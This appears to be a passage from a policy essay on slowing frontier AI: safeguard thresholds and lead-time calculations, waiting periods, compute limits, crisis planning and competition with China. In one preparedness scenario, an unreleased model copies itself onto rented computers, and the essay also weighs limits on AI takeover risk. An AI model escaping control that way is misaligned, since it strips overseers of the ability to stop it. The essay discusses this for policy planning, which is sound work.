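Steps can fail if risk rises gradually without anyone calling a halt, or so fast that a model skips a step. Fixed baselines help with the first problem. For the second, the rule could require a model that jumps two levels to have the safeguards for both before release.

Someone will still want to cancel the rule when it begins to hurt, as Congress does with its pay-as-you-go penalties. Amodei's legislative proposals would make an AI rule harder to remove completely, though that is not their stated purpose. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the federal law. Those constraints would survive if Congress repealed its own rule.

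Advance notice would help too. California gives companies up to 30 days after weakening their safety policies to explain the change. If it required the explanation 30 days beforehand, employees, customers and regulators would have time to object. Companies should still be able to correct bad thresholds, and they could tighten their rules immediately. Publicity is a weak penalty if nobody is paying attention, but it would be easy to require.

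### How early does the threshold have to be?

A threshold set at the dangerous level leaves no time to build safeguards. If the safeguards take *m* months to build and the measured capability doubles every *d* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during the work. The threshold has to be below the dangerous level by at least that factor.

If safeguards take nine months and capability doubles every four months, capability doubles 2.25 times and the factor is about 4.8. If testers need another two months to confirm that a model has reached the threshold, the factor rises to about 6.7. The table applies this calculation to a hypothetical danger that begins when a model can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours.

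| Time needed | Doubling time | Factor | Where to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months to build safeguards | 4 months | 4.8 | 8.4-hour tasks |
| The same, plus 2 months of testing | 4 months | 6.7 | 5.9-hour tasks |
| The same, plus up to 6 months' wait for the next test | 4 months | 19 | 2.1-hour tasks |
| 9 months to build, 2 to test | 8 months | 2.6 | 15.4-hour tasks |
| 3 months to build, 2 to test | 4 months | 2.4 | 16.8-hour tasks |

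A company that tests infrequently has to set its threshold further below the danger, because a model that reaches the threshold the day after a test can go unnoticed until the next one. A six-month gap between tests nearly triples the safety factor needed. If the company has done most of the work before any model reaches the threshold, as Anthropic had with ASL-3, it can set the threshold much closer to the danger and will have fewer false alarms.

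The calculation assumes steady growth, which is doubtful when AI helps build AI. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after a model reached the threshold, a margin meant to last 11 months would last five and a half.

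It also assumes a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Task length is roughly such a scale, but a success rate is not. On the 32-step network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026 and never finished in ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished six times. Anyone tracking only complete takeovers would have seen the success rate go from zero to 60 percent, which can't be expressed as a number of doublings. Tracking the average number of steps would have given some warning, so early thresholds should use partial progress where testers can measure it.

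### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but only through a defined process.
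- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. The wait would also be bearable, because it would not by itself stop the company from selling the model.

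The word "significantly" matters because a company could make a series of small improvements and argue that none was large enough to count. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every improvement from January 2027. Even then, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

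In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results do not independently confirm Lifland's, since both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model. But both delays are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei wrote about in September.

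Companies have a reason to want a 90-day wait written into law. Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A company that waited alone could lose its lead, whereas a wait required by law would also hold back its American competitors. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects President Trump to veto any regulation the new Democratic Congress passes.

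### Limiting computing power

The AI Futures Project wants a longer delay. Its August 2026 plan starts with a stopgap pause on improving frontier models. Companies would then have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Alternatively, they could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

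Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the plan requires companies to publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to make better models would be doing research that its competitors could read. The requirement might begin at 5 percent while regulators worked out which secrets to exempt from publication.

The group thought the best system would eventually limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The group's illustrative maximum is about 1 percent a month, which it calls enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog that the science of risk assessment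 was too immature for this and that simpler limits should come first.

Larsen and Dean (2026) worked out one such limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They roughly estimate that letting no more than 15 percent of computing power go to improving capabilities from January 2027 would delay the runaway AI progress they expect by a year. They are not very confident about the details and concede that it is hard to define which research improves capabilities. Still, outsiders can check this measure before a model exists, which they cannot do with a capability test.

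### Preparing without a forecast

A trigger is of little use if nobody has the means to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments spend less effort predicting which AI disaster is most likely and more working out which capabilities they would need in many different ones. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

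The method starts with a varied set of scenarios. For each of four kinds of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks), the team chose scenarios to cover every combination of three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the list would not just reflect the team's own fears. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down.

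In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on its list and judged that most of those 13 would not be ready in time without specific preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so one missing ability could ruin the whole response. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities, which suggests that governments could start there before agreeing on how likely each danger is. But the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per ability, and they present the results only as an illustration.

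This kind of planning can reduce *m*, the time between the alarm and a working response, as existing export controls did for the Commerce Department in June 2026. It does not replace a trigger, because it does not determine when a government should act.

### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a US trigger is that Chinese developers would not have to obey it. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better security for model weights, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The AI Futures Project put the US lead at about four to eight months in August. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It added that racing ahead with poor security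 could give China a better model to steal.

If these estimates are right, the US could tolerate a delay of a few months from its own trigger, but not one of several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. Audited records of computing power might supply some of that proof, but the AI Futures Project thinks checking on a foreign government would also require special monitoring hardware, which developers still have to build.

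### Acting too early or too late

A trigger can also stop a harmless model. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little. If missing a real danger would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent. Even so, a long series of needless stops could use up public patience and the lead over China. A short wait after every new model avoids part of this problem, because a routine wait is not a warning and so cannot be a false alarm.

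Westover has the opposite worry, that waiting for a condition to be met may mean acting too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not plan to brake near the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than he expects. In the lead-time calculation, weak brakes correspond to a value of *m* that turns out to be too low. Westover adds that other countries will more readily believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later, and that governments could hardly negotiate an agreement in the last weeks. He would start now with something like a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

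Starting immediately has drawbacks too, since the US can use up its lead only once. In August the members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether slowing down aggressively then would clearly help or make little difference. They all thought it should begin by the time an automated coder exists, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030.

A government could combine the two approaches by starting a modest waiting period on a fixed date and using capability thresholds to lengthen it. Officials would then have a working system to tighten when a test result alarmed them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that governments will eventually try to slow AI, and will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then. The AI Futures Project recommends trial runs for the same reason, beginning with a requirement that companies devote 5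 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research.
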